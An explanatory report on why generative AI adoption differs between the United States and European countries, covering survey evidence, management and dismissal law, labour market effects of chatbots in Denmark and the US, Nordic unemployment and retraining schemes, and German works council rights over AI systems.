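Bick and colleagues also asked users how many extra hours they would have needed in the previous week without AI. Averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI, the estimated savings were 2.3 percent of working hours in the United States and 1.4 percent in the six European countries, ranging from 1.0 percent in France to 1.8 percent in Britain. In a 40-hour week, that is about 55 minutes in the United States and 34 in Europe. These figures rest on users' guesses about how long their work would have taken without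 AI, and nobody checked whether they used the saved time to produce more.

The industries that use AI most have also had faster productivity growth. Bick and colleagues calculate that, if this relationship held for whole economies, America's higher use than Europe's would correspond to about 3.2 percentage points of additional productivity growth since 2022. They stress that this is a correlation. The estimate is also more than three times the transatlantic difference in time saved, so the industries that use AI most were probably growing faster for other reasons too.

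The gap in AI use between the United States and Europe is smaller outside work. Americans were 18 to 68 percent more likely than people in the European countries to use AI at work, and 11 to 41 percent more likely to use it elsewhere. General enthusiasm for technology may explain part of the gap, but something about workplaces seems to widen it.

The ranking of the European countries is less certain. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks households whether they have used generative AI in the past three months and for what purpose. Its 2025 figures for use at work differ from those of Bick and colleagues by 9.9 percentage points for Germany and 12.5 for Italy. These differences are about as large as the whole range between Britain and Italy, which is less than 11 points.

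### Newer surveys

More recent figures for Europe are much higher. Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) found that the share of workers using AI in eleven euro area countries rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). The median user reported saving three hours a week.

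Differences of seven points or more between surveys can come from wording and sampling alone, so a higher European figure doesn't mean that Europe has overtaken the United States. Bick and colleagues put American use at 43 percent. Only weeks later, in February 2026, a Gallup poll put it at 50 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Poleg's *Using Generative AI, and Saving Time With It* reports that the American survey Bick and colleagues build on still showed nearly four in ten in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure counts only people who had used AI for work in the past week.

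Growth within a single survey is more informative, but the results conflict. The ECB economists found that use rose 11 points in a year, while Bick and colleagues found almost no change in Germany, France and Italy over about eight months. European use may have accelerated after January 2026, or one of the surveys may have measured the trend inaccurately. The evidence that American workers are pulling further ahead is therefore weaker than the evidence that they were ahead in early 2026.

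### What firms report

AI use in Europe looks stronger in surveys of firms. Eurostat asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of eight AI technologies, including older ones such as image recognition. In early 2025, 20 percent of firms in the European Union used at least one. The share was above 35 percent in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, and below 10 percent in Greece, Poland and Romania.

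At the time, the US Census Bureau asked employers a narrower question, whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks, which leaves out uses such as marketing and accounting. By this measure, 7 percent of American firms used AI, compared with 4 percent in the European Union. Among European countries, only Sweden, at 9 percent, and Austria were ahead of the United States.

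Bick and colleagues estimated the broader American figure from the relationship between the two measures across European countries. Countries where more firms use AI in production also have more firms that use it for any purpose (the correlation is 0.86). Based on this relationship, about 34 percent of American firms would use AI for some purpose, roughly the Dutch figure and slightly below the three Nordic ones. The estimate falls to 30 percent when they exclude firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does.

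When the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover any business function, only 17 percent of firms said they used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives a figure of about 18 percent for the end of the year. Other surveys have found much higher numbers. They include a large survey of individual German workplaces, described in *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026), and a survey of senior executives by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Bick and colleagues. Il Sole 24 Ore reports on another, an ECB survey of more than 5,000 firms.

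| Survey | What counts as use | Share of firms or workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, early 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | US 7% |
| US Census Bureau, November 2025 | AI in any business function | US 17% |
| Eurostat, early 2025 | Any of eight listed technologies | EU 20%, Germany 26% |
| Friedrich and Kagerl, 2025 | Generative AI | Germany 24% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Any technology on a list | US 78%, Germany 65% |
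| ECB, late 2025 | Any use, however slight | Euro area 70%, but 7% for intensive use |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. A list of technologies reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. When the Census Bureau tried a list in the winter of 2023–24, the American figure rose from 5.0 to 8.8 percent, although the Bureau also extended the period covered from two weeks to six months. The results also depend on who answers. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about their own use of AI first, which may have led some to count it as the firm's. Their American sample also seems to include too many large firms, which use AI more.

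Worker and firm surveys can also rank countries differently because one counts workers and the other counts firms. In a firm survey, a firm where one accountant uses AI counts the same as a firm where everyone does. The Nordic countries could therefore lead in the share of firms using AI while the United States leads in the share of workers using it.

### Splitting the gap in two

In all seven countries, AI use is higher among graduates, younger people, computer specialists, managers and staff of large workplaces. The United States may simply have more of these people. Bick and colleagues measure how much of the gap this composition effect explains with a standard method called an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition:

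A_c − A_US = (X_c − X_US) β_US + X_c (β_c − β_US)

A_c is the share of workers in country c who use AI. X_c describes the make-up of its workforce by education, age, sex, occupation, industry and workplace size, and β_c measures how strongly each of these characteristics predicts AI use there. The first term on the right is the part of the gap that comes from having a different mix of workers. The second is the part that remains when similar workers use AI at different rates. (The working paper prints X_US in the second term, but the two sides are equal only with X_c.)

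Suppose 40 percent of American workers have a degree, and that 60 percent of graduates and 30 percent of other workers use AI. Overall use is then 42 percent. In another country, 30 percent of workers have a degree, and 45 percent of graduates and 25 percent of others use AI, so overall use is 31 percent. If both groups there used AI at American rates, the total would be 39 percent. So 3 percentage points of the 11-point gap come from having fewer graduates, and the other 8 come from lower use within each group.

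Bick and colleagues applied this to employees in both rounds of their survey. The average European gap was 10.9 points, of which differences in composition explained 6.1. Occupation, industry and workplace size accounted for two-thirds of the explained part, and education, age and sex for the rest. Blandin puts the explained share lower, at between a third and a half of the gap, in an interview for Brookings' *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?*.

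The contrast between Sweden and Britain matters more for the theory than the averages do. Differences in the mix of jobs and people explain all of Sweden's gap with the United States, so with the American mix, Swedish workers would use AI about as much as Americans do. These differences explain none of Britain's gap, and with the American mix British use would be even lower. This is the opposite of what we would expect if coordinated institutions held back AI use among otherwise similar workers, since Sweden has a coordinated economy and Britain a liberal one.

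Germany fits the theory better because much of its gap remains after adjusting for industry and firm size, but much of the gap in France and Italy remains too. The adjustment may also remove part of the effect of institutions, but that can't explain why the prediction fails for Britain.

### Encouragement from employers

Employers' attitudes explain most of the difference in AI use that remains after accounting for composition. Bick and colleagues found that 48 percent of American employees said their employer encouraged them to use AI, compared with 24 percent in France and Italy. Among people whose employers provided neither AI tools nor training, 47 percent of those who were encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10 percent of those who were not. Training made no difference once the researchers controlled for encouragement and tools.

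With encouragement added to the decomposition, it and composition together explained more than 95 percent of the gap in five of the six European countries and 67 percent in Britain.

This result shows where the gap arises but explains little about why. An employer that urges its staff to use AI has already decided to adopt it, so encouragement is partly another measure of adoption. Respondents also reported both the encouragement and their own use, and people who use AI may be more likely to notice when their manager recommends it. The result also doesn't explain why American employers encourage AI use more.

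ZEW's *Employees Use AI* reports that more than half of German employees use AI at work, mostly through applications that their employer did not introduce. German employers may therefore be more hesitant about AI than their staff. ZEW's share is well above the German figure in the seven-country survey, probably because the ZEW researchers counted AI more broadly.

### Management quality or managerial freedom

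Bick and colleagues suggest that management practices influence how much employers encourage AI use. They asked workers how far they agreed that rewards at their workplace depend on individual performance, that promotion depends on performance more than on length of service, and that someone acts when a person consistently performs poorly, then combined the answers into an index. AI use was 9.6 percentage points higher among workers who scored one standard deviation higher on the index. The United States had the highest average score.

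Research on earlier technology suggests the same. The World Management Survey scores countries by interviewing factory managers about how they run their plants. Across nine countries, these scores have a correlation of 0.83 with the share of firms that use AI in production. The scores date from 2013–14, so generative AI cannot have influenced them. But nine countries is a very small sample, and countries with high scores also tend to be rich.

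Management and institutions overlap as explanations, because all three statements describe things that labour institutions restrict. A collective agreement that sets pay by skill and job grade leaves less room for individual rewards. Agreements may also tie promotion to length of service, and dismissal law makes it harder to act on poor performance. Silicon Continent gives employment protection as one reason for Europe's lower scores, alongside weak competition and family management. The index therefore partly measures how much freedom managers have over individual employees, which is one of the defining features of a liberal economy. If dismissal law lowers the index and a low index leads to less encouragement, then a calculation that attributes the gap to management includes the law's effect through management.

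However, institutions seem to explain only part of the differences in AI use. In the St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026), Bick and colleagues find that the relationship holds inside every country they studied. National dismissal law cannot explain why one British firm encourages AI and another doesn't. In Britain, where employers are relatively free, 2 percent of the worst-managed tenth of firms used AI in 2023, compared with 20 percent of the best-managed tenth.

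Bick and colleagues cite earlier research by Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), which found that American-owned companies operating in Europe also score higher than local ones. These companies are subject to European labour law, so that law must allow managers more freedom than many of them use.

The index also stops predicting AI use once the researchers control for encouragement, tools and training. Individual bonuses and the threat of dismissal therefore don't seem to drive people to use AI by themselves. A Swedish firm bound by a collective agreement can still buy AI licences and tell its staff to try the tools.

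Americans use AI more than Europeans only in workplaces with more than ten employees. Both explanations could account for this, because very small employers are often exempt from dismissal law and also have little formal management. Comparing workers with and without a collective agreement in the same industry and country would better distinguish between the explanations.

### Dismissal rules and staff turnover

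Countries with strict dismissal rules also differ from those with lenient rules in many other ways. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, partly address this problem by comparing industries within countries. They use Eurostat's firm survey for 15 EU countries and 24 industries between 2021 and 2025.

Their reasoning is that dismissal rules matter most in industries where staff turnover is high. A firm that rarely changes its workforce will seldom come up against the rules. If strict rules discourage AI, adoption should fall furthest behind in the high-turnover industries of strict countries. Reduced to the part about dismissal, their equation is

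adoption_cit = δ (S_c × T_i) + φ_c + φ_i + φ_t + other factors + ε_cit

for country c, industry i and year t. S_c is the strictness of the country's rules and T_i is the industry's turnover. The three φ terms, called fixed effects, absorb whatever is common to a country, an industry or a year, and ε_cit is the part that the equation leaves unexplained. A negative δ means that strict rules go with lower adoption especially where turnover is high.

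The following invented figures show how this works.

| Share of firms using AI | Lenient country | Strict country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-turnover industry | 25% | 22% | −3 points |
| High-turnover industry | 30% | 20% | −10 points |

The strict country is behind in both industries, perhaps because it is poorer or has slower internet connections. The method attributes the 3 points that both industries share to the country as a whole, and δ measures the extra 7 points in the high-turnover industry.

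Cette and colleagues find that rigid hiring and firing rules are associated with lower AI adoption in high-turnover industries. They suggest that the rules make it more expensive to reorganise a workforce around a new technology, and that firms hesitate to accept this cost while the returns from AI are uncertain. They measured the rules before the study period, so the association cannot come from governments tightening them in response to AI.

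The method can't show whether strict rules reduce adoption in a country overall, because the country effect would absorb any loss or benefit shared equally by all industries. Cette and colleagues acknowledge that such a benefit is possible, because job protection can encourage training. Other national rules that matter most in high-turnover industries, such as minimum pay scales, could also produce a negative δ.

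Dismissal rules are one of many influences on adoption in the study's results. Adoption is also lower where more firms lack data or expertise, have incompatible systems or see no use for AI. It is lower, too, where suppliers of important inputs such as energy and business services face little competition. It is higher where firms have invested more in computer training and good organisation. The study does not include the United States or Britain, so it cannot show how much dismissal law contributes to the transatlantic gap.

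### Workers with a say

By Hall and Soskice's reasoning, strong worker representation might slow adoption too. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) provides evidence on a related form of worker voice, individual employees' influence over workplace decisions. It uses the European Working Conditions Survey, which interviewed about 36,600 workers in person across 35 countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. The European survey sampled workers at random, unlike the seven-country survey.

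On average, 12 percent used generative AI for their job, with national figures from under 3 percent to about 25 percent. Henseke first estimated each occupation's exposure, meaning how far generative AI could help with its tasks. He then examined which conditions strengthened the link between exposure and actual use, which he calls the gradient. In simplified form,

use = a + (b + c × say) × exposure

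where a positive c means that exposure leads to more use among people with more influence at work. A warehouse worker whose tasks AI can hardly help with will make little use of it either way. For a translator or an analyst, having a say may make a considerable difference.

Henseke found that c was positive. University education and work involving analysis or problem-solving also steepened the gradient, but workplace size did not. The gradient was also steeper in countries where more people used computers and received training at work. These results fit the idea that secure, skilled workers with some influence will adopt a tool that helps them, and they weaken the claim that worker voice necessarily slows the adoption of technology. But employers may give more influence to people who would have experimented anyway.

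Individual influence also differs from the legal rights of a works council, which can delay a system that employees would like to use. Henseke's data come from an early stage of adoption, so workers probably began much of this use on their own initiative. Henseke contrasts this worker-led pattern with the results of Bick and colleagues, where employer encouragement plays the dominant role.

### Where adoption divides

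The table brings together the most comparable figures, grouped by Hall and Soskice's classification.

| Country | Type of economy | Workers using generative AI, early 2026 | Firms using any AI, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Liberal | 43% | 34% (projected) |
| Britain | Liberal | 36% | – |
| Ireland | Liberal | – | 20% |
| Sweden | Coordinated | Between Germany and Britain | Over 35% |
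| Netherlands | Coordinated | Between Germany and Britain | About 34% |
| Denmark, Finland | Coordinated | – | Over 35% |
| Germany | Coordinated | Between France and Sweden | 26% |
| France | Neither | 28% | – |
| Italy | Neither | 26% | – |

Adoption is not consistently higher in liberal economies than in coordinated ones. The two liberal countries in the worker survey rank first and second, but Sweden and the Netherlands are close behind Britain. In the firm data, adoption in the Nordic countries is at least as high as in the United States, and Ireland, the only liberal economy in Eurostat's figures, is no higher than the EU average. Denmark and Sweden are both among the leaders, although Denmark makes dismissal easy and Sweden protects permanent staff more strictly.

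Adoption differs more clearly between regions of Europe, and is higher in the north and west than in the south and east. Richer countries generally have higher adoption, as they did with earlier technologies, so income probably explains much of this difference. France is the main exception, because it is nearly as rich as its northern neighbours but has much lower adoption. It belongs to Hall and Soskice's "Mediterranean" group, and its low adoption fits their prediction that countries with mixed institutions perform worse, but Denmark's high adoption does not.

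Germany comes closest to the prediction for a coordinated economy. The share of work hours in which Germans use AI is less than a third of the American share, and differences in the two countries' jobs and workers explain only part of the gap. But comparing only Germany and the United States would be misleading, because the figures for Sweden, Denmark and Finland contradict the conclusion that coordination slows adoption.

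## Pay and jobs after the arrival of chatbots in Denmark and the United States

Danish workers use generative AI about as much as Americans do, and their employers can hire and dismiss people almost as cheaply. But collective agreements cover 81 percent of Danish employees, and Denmark gives people who lose their jobs much more support than the United States does. If these institutions affect who gains from chatbots, pay and jobs should have changed differently in the two countries after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

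The best-known findings differ sharply. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found no effect of chatbots on pay or working hours in Denmark. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations. However, the Danish study compares people who use chatbots with people who don't, while the American one compares occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could affect less, so both findings can be true of the same country.

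### Danish chatbot users and their pay

The Danish study first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. It covers workers in eleven occupations in which chatbots can save time: teachers, office clerks, journalists, accountants, software developers, legal staff, and people who work in marketing, HR, financial advice, IT support and customer service. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 of these workers to a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the second survey, which provides most of the results. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

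Employers strongly influenced how much workers used chatbots. Among workers whose employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided a tool or training, 41 percent had used a chatbot for work and 7 percent did so daily. These shares were 76 and 18 percent with encouragement alone, and 93 and 28 percent with encouragement, a company chatbot and training. Users whose employers encouraged them were also more likely to report saving time and doing better work.

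Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the time saved by combining how often people used chatbots with how many minutes they said they saved on a day of use. Someone who saves about 37 minutes once a week, for example, saves roughly 1.6 percent of their working time. The average user saved about 3 percent, with occupational averages ranging from 0.7 percent for teachers to 6.1 percent for marketing professionals. Among those who saved time, 85 percent spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took longer breaks or more leisure.

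Chatbot users do earn more than similar colleagues. The difference is about 9 percent for users whose employers encourage chatbots and 4 percent for other users. But they already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers compared how pay changed:

effect = (change in users' pay since November 2022) − (change in non-users' pay over the same period)

The non-users worked in the same occupations, were similar in age, sex and experience, and had employers who did not encourage chatbots. The estimated effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages are close to zero, and the margins of error rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Daily users and people who said they saved more than an hour a day did no better. When asked directly, 97.7 percent of users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

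If employers had passed on the full 3 percent of time saved as higher pay, the study would have detected it. But a pay rise of 1 percent, or a third of the time saved, would fit within the margin of error.

Centralised bargaining doesn't seem to explain why pay stayed flat. National agreements set most teachers' pay, while nearly all software developers negotiate with their own employer, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect for either group, though the margins of error for single occupations are much wider than 2 percent. Workers may overestimate the time they save, or accept the same pay because chatbots make their work more pleasant. Employers may also have absorbed the gain by giving people new work. About 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks where the employer promoted chatbots, compared with about 8 percent where it didn't. Some of these tasks exist only because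 of AI, such as checking whether pupils wrote their own homework.

Chatbot users did change occupation more often than non-users. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danes who had a job at both dates. This doesn't show that chatbots raised their pay, because the comparison group includes people who stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation because they have found a better-paid job.

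### Young Americans in exposed occupations

The American study uses records from ADP, a payroll company. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The records don't show which firms or workers use AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by how much a language model could speed up their tasks, and divide them into five groups from least to most exposed.

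Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The 19 percent shortfall follows from these two figures:

shortfall = 1 − (1 − 0.11) / (1 + 0.10) ≈ 0.19

So a firm had about 81 young people in exposed jobs for every 100 it would have had if these jobs had grown like others, a shortfall of 19 percent. The gap came from slower hiring rather than dismissals, as separations fell in both exposed and unexposed jobs. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported 13 and then 16 percent, but they used a different method that adjusted for conditions at each firm.

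Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent. Base pay also changed little with exposure, though the records exclude bonuses and shares. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports a better result for workers overall, with higher earnings in exposed occupations and little or no effect on unemployment.

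Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not consistently in the second. This pattern is harder to explain by a general slump in office work.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

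The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Either could have reduced openings for young people even if AI had no effect.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that interest rates affect total employment but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In the August 2026 version of their main study, young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes this gap to 17.8 points. But the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Leaving out computer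 occupations or technology firms also changes the result little, which counts against over-hiring in technology as the main cause.

The pandemic explains part of the fall. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to unexposed ones by mid-2020, then lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain, returning the two groups to their 2018–19 positions by late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

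Education is a more serious problem for attributing the gap to AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap from 18 to 9 points, and in a second sample of firms the adjusted gap is too small to distinguish from zero. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic may have made recent graduates less attractive to employers. But AI is also good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect.

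The payroll data may also overstate the gap for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points at ADP's clients but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources closely match for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Young people whom large firms did not hire may have found similar work at firms outside the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present their figures as estimates of AI's effect. There is strong evidence that fewer young people are entering exposed office jobs, but it is uncertain how much of the decline is due to AI.

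### The American comparison in the Nordic countries

In an appendix, Humlum and Vestergaard repeat the American age comparison with Danish records and find that employment of people aged 22 to 25 also fell in many exposed occupations, including software development, law, marketing and IT support. Across the eleven occupations, this age group's share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8 percent. The two countries are therefore more alike than the main findings suggest.

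In the Danish data, the fall apparently did not happen at firms that had adopted chatbots. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots employed about the same share of young people as they would have otherwise, with a margin of error of a third of a percentage point. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so even the largest fall consistent with the data would reduce the overall share by 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of the actual decline.

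This is good evidence that staff with chatbots were not replacing junior colleagues in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't rule out other effects of AI. Employers may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they encouraged chatbot use at the time. A company that replaced its help desk with an automated system would count as a non-adopter if it never encouraged its remaining staff to use a chatbot.

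Sweden comes closest to the American result. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses records of all employees to compare exposed and less exposed jobs within the same employer. By the first half of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen 5.5 percent relative to other jobs, while employment of people over 50 had risen 1.3 percent. As in the United States, the cause was mainly slower hiring, according to an article in ProMarket.

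Sweden also offers a better test of the interest rate explanation, because its central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. Lodefalk and colleagues examined 4.6 million job advertisements and found that advertisements for occupations exposed to AI began to decline when rates rose. Any further decline after ChatGPT's release was too small to distinguish from zero. The gap in young people's employment, however, widened mainly in 2024 and 2025. Higher interest rates may therefore have reduced job openings generally, while another factor changed who was hired.

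Norway and Finland show no such gap. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) found a decline in employment among young software developers in Norway but none across the most exposed occupations as a whole, though its estimate is imprecise. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) attributes the modest decline in young people's employment there to demographic change.

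| Country | Data end | What the study compares | Result for people aged about 22–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall |
| Denmark | December 2024 | Age groups within exposed occupations | Decline in many occupations |
| Denmark | December 2024 | Workplaces that do and don't encourage chatbots | No difference |
| Sweden | June 2025 | More and less exposed jobs at the same employer | 5.5% relative fall |
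| Norway | February 2026 | More and less exposed private-sector occupations | No clear difference (imprecise) |
| Finland | – | Age groups by exposure, following the American design | No decline linked to AI |

The Swedish figure is not directly comparable with the American 19 percent because the methods differ. The earlier American estimate of 16 percent, which also compared jobs within firms, is a closer match, but it still uses a different measure of exposure and a slightly later period. Even if a gap of ten points is real, national institutions may not be the cause. Within the United States, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 21 percent in the West and 7 percent in the South, although the two regions share much of their labour law.

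Employment protection is not consistently related to the results either. If dismissing workers is expensive, firms might respond to AI by hiring fewer people. Hernæs and Kostøl cite a study of 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026), which found that exposure to AI reduced job advertisements more where protection was stricter. Sweden fits this pattern, but Norway also has strong protection and shows no clear decline among young workers, while the United States has weak protection and the largest decline.

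Most of this evidence comes from an early stage of the technology. The Danish data end in December 2024, when using AI at work usually meant asking ChatGPT for a draft or an answer. The agents of 2026 are far more capable and can carry out long tasks with little supervision, so flat pay and stable jobs among chatbot users in 2024 cannot establish how agents will affect workers. Only the American data extend well into 2026, and the gap in those data was still widening.

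### What happens to a dismissed clerk

AI has hardly tested Denmark's flexicurity system, since the Danish study found no extra job losses at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The system's rules still indicate what would happen if such losses occurred.

Suppose an employer automates the work of an office clerk who has been in the job for four years. She earns 36,000 kroner a month in Denmark or $4,000 a month in Texas. Benefits vary widely between American states, and Texas is neither the most nor the least generous. The table uses 2025 rules, ignores tax, and assumes that the Danish clerk has long belonged to an unemployment insurance fund, since membership is voluntary.

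| | Denmark | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Notice required by law | 4 months | None for a single dismissal |
| Unemployment benefit | About 24,800 kroner a month for 3 months, then about 21,100 | $480 a week |
| Longest period of benefit | 2 years | 26 weeks |
| Income in the first year if she finds no work | 323,900 kroner, or 75% of her old pay | $12,480, or 26% of her old pay |
| Income in the first year if she starts a similar job after 3 months | 100% of her old pay | 88% of her old pay |

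The year starts on the day the clerk learns of her dismissal. The Danish clerk receives four months of normal pay (144,000 kroner), three months of benefits at the higher rate (74,400) and five at the lower rate (105,500). The Texan clerk receives 26 payments of $480 and then nothing. In Florida she would get at most $275 a week, and the payments could end after as few as 12 weeks.

Danish benefits are less generous to this clerk than their reputation suggests. The official rate is 90 percent of previous earnings, but a ceiling limits her benefits to 69 percent of her old pay at first and 59 percent later. Much of her advantage in the first year comes from the notice period, when she can look for work while still on full pay. The long duration of benefits matters more if her occupation is shrinking and a new job is hard to find, because after a year without work she could still draw benefits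 for another 16 months.

Retraining is also easier to get in Denmark. If the clerk has a vocational qualification, she can choose a course of up to six weeks from an approved list, such as payroll administration, and keep her benefits while she attends. Public money covers the fee up to a limit. In Texas she can ask her local workforce board for a federally funded training grant, but the board decides whether she qualifies and its budget is limited. Six weeks may be enough to move from general office work to payroll, but it is too short to enter a new profession, and the course will help little if AI is about to take over payroll too.

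Most of the decline among young people seems to have come from employers hiring fewer of them, and neither system does much for someone who is never hired. Denmark does more, because new graduates can join an insurance fund and draw a reduced benefit for up to a year even if they have never had a job. A young Texan without a work history gets no unemployment benefit.

### Sweden's transition agreement

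Sweden pays people to retrain before they lose their jobs as well as after. Employers and unions negotiated the arrangement, and parliament wrote much of it into law in 2022. In exchange, employers gained more freedom over dismissals. They must still generally dismiss the most recently hired people first, but each employer may now exempt three people from that order. They also no longer have to keep paying someone while a court decides whether the dismissal was lawful.

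In return, Swedish workers gained a right to apply for up to 44 weeks of full-time study on 80 percent of their pay, up to a ceiling. Funds set up by collective agreement add to this for higher earners. The course must strengthen the applicant's position in the labour market. Applicants can still be in work, so a clerk who sees AI taking over her tasks could train as an accountant's assistant or begin a longer technical course without waiting to be dismissed. The 44 weeks allow a change of occupation, whereas Denmark's six weeks are meant to get an unemployed person back to work quickly.

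Tens of thousands of people applied in the first year. The student finance agency could not keep up, and many applicants were still waiting for a decision when their courses began. These delays are a serious weakness in a scheme for people whose jobs are changing quickly, because few can afford to resign or take leave before they know whether they will be paid.

The rules also exclude the age group with the clearest losses in the Swedish data. Applicants must be at least 27 and have worked for about eight of the past fourteen years, so a 24-year-old who cannot find a first job in software does not qualify. She can use Sweden's ordinary student grants and loans, but these long predate the agreement and pay much less.

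The reform took effect in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, which makes the Swedish employment figures harder to interpret. Lodefalk and colleagues already warn that the rule on dismissing recent hires first could account for part of the difference between age groups. Their comparison removes the effects of anything that affects all of an employer's jobs equally, but the new dismissal rules may have had a larger effect in some occupations than in others.

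## Works councils and AI in German companies

German law gives employees a say in AI systems before their employer starts using them. Through their works council, employees can demand information about a new system, discuss its effects and sometimes block its use until the council and the employer agree. Danish unemployment benefits and Swedish study grants instead help people whose jobs AI has changed or may soon change.

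### An office assistant under the Works Constitution Act

Suppose an insurance company in Cologne with 600 employees wants to give its claims staff an AI assistant. The assistant drafts letters, summarises files and writes the minutes of video meetings. It also logs who used it, when, and what they typed. Most of the works council's rights over such a system come from the *Works Constitution Act*, which the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs provides in English.

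Those rights begin while the company is still planning. Management must give the council the relevant documents, explain what the assistant does and discuss how it will affect employees. Management must do this early enough for the council's suggestions to influence the plan, but it doesn't have to accept them. If management refuses to share information or talk, the council can go to the labour court.

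Few works council members can judge from a vendor's brochure what an AI system records, so the council may bring in an outside expert at the company's expense. For other subjects the council must show that it needs an expert, but for AI it does not have to. The council and the company must still agree on the person and the fee. Zöllner (2024) explains in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that this is one of three AI-specific rules parliament added in 2021. The other two concern planning and selection guidelines. Public offices come under separate laws without such rules, and some observers want parliament to add them.

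So far the council can only ask and advise. Its strongest right, in Section 87 of the Act, covers technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. According to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, the courts consider only whether a device is suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The insurer bought its assistant to write letters, but the assistant's log of names, times and prompts clearly makes it suitable for monitoring.

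Meeting minutes written by Microsoft's assistant Copilot raise the same issue, because anyone can see who said what, as CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, a law firm's guide, points out. Employers' representatives accept that the rule reaches this far. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from a textile employers' association, states that the rule covers any AI system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible.

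The insurer therefore needs the council's agreement before its staff start using the assistant. If it goes ahead anyway, a court can order it to stop, and may decide that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. The council also has codetermination rights over health and safety, which could matter if the assistant speeds up the work or makes it more stressful.

A year later, the insurer wants the assistant to rank employees for transfers to another department. The council must consent to selection guidelines, which are the criteria for choosing people for recruitment, transfer or dismissal, even if an AI system helped to draw them up. An assistant that only answers questions and drafts text would not normally trigger this right, according to the law firm Covington's checklist for employers, *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026).

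| What the insurer does | What the council can do | Can the council block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the assistant | Demand documents, discuss the effects | No |
| Explains how the system works | Bring in an expert at the company's expense | No |
| Introduces a system that logs its users | Withhold agreement | Yes, until both sides agree or the conciliation board decides |
| Uses AI to rank staff for transfers | Withhold consent to the criteria | Yes, until both sides agree or the conciliation board decides |
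| Reorganises a department around AI and cuts many jobs | Negotiate over the plan, insist on compensation | No, but it can force the company to agree a compensation scheme |

### The conciliation board and the agreement

If the two sides can't agree on the logs, either can call in a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on a neutral chair or let the labour court choose one. The chair votes only if a first vote without the chair produces no majority. With two members on each side, a dispute over how long to keep the logs might end 2–2 and then 3–2. Because the chair may have the deciding vote, each side has a reason to make a moderate offer. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement between the two sides.

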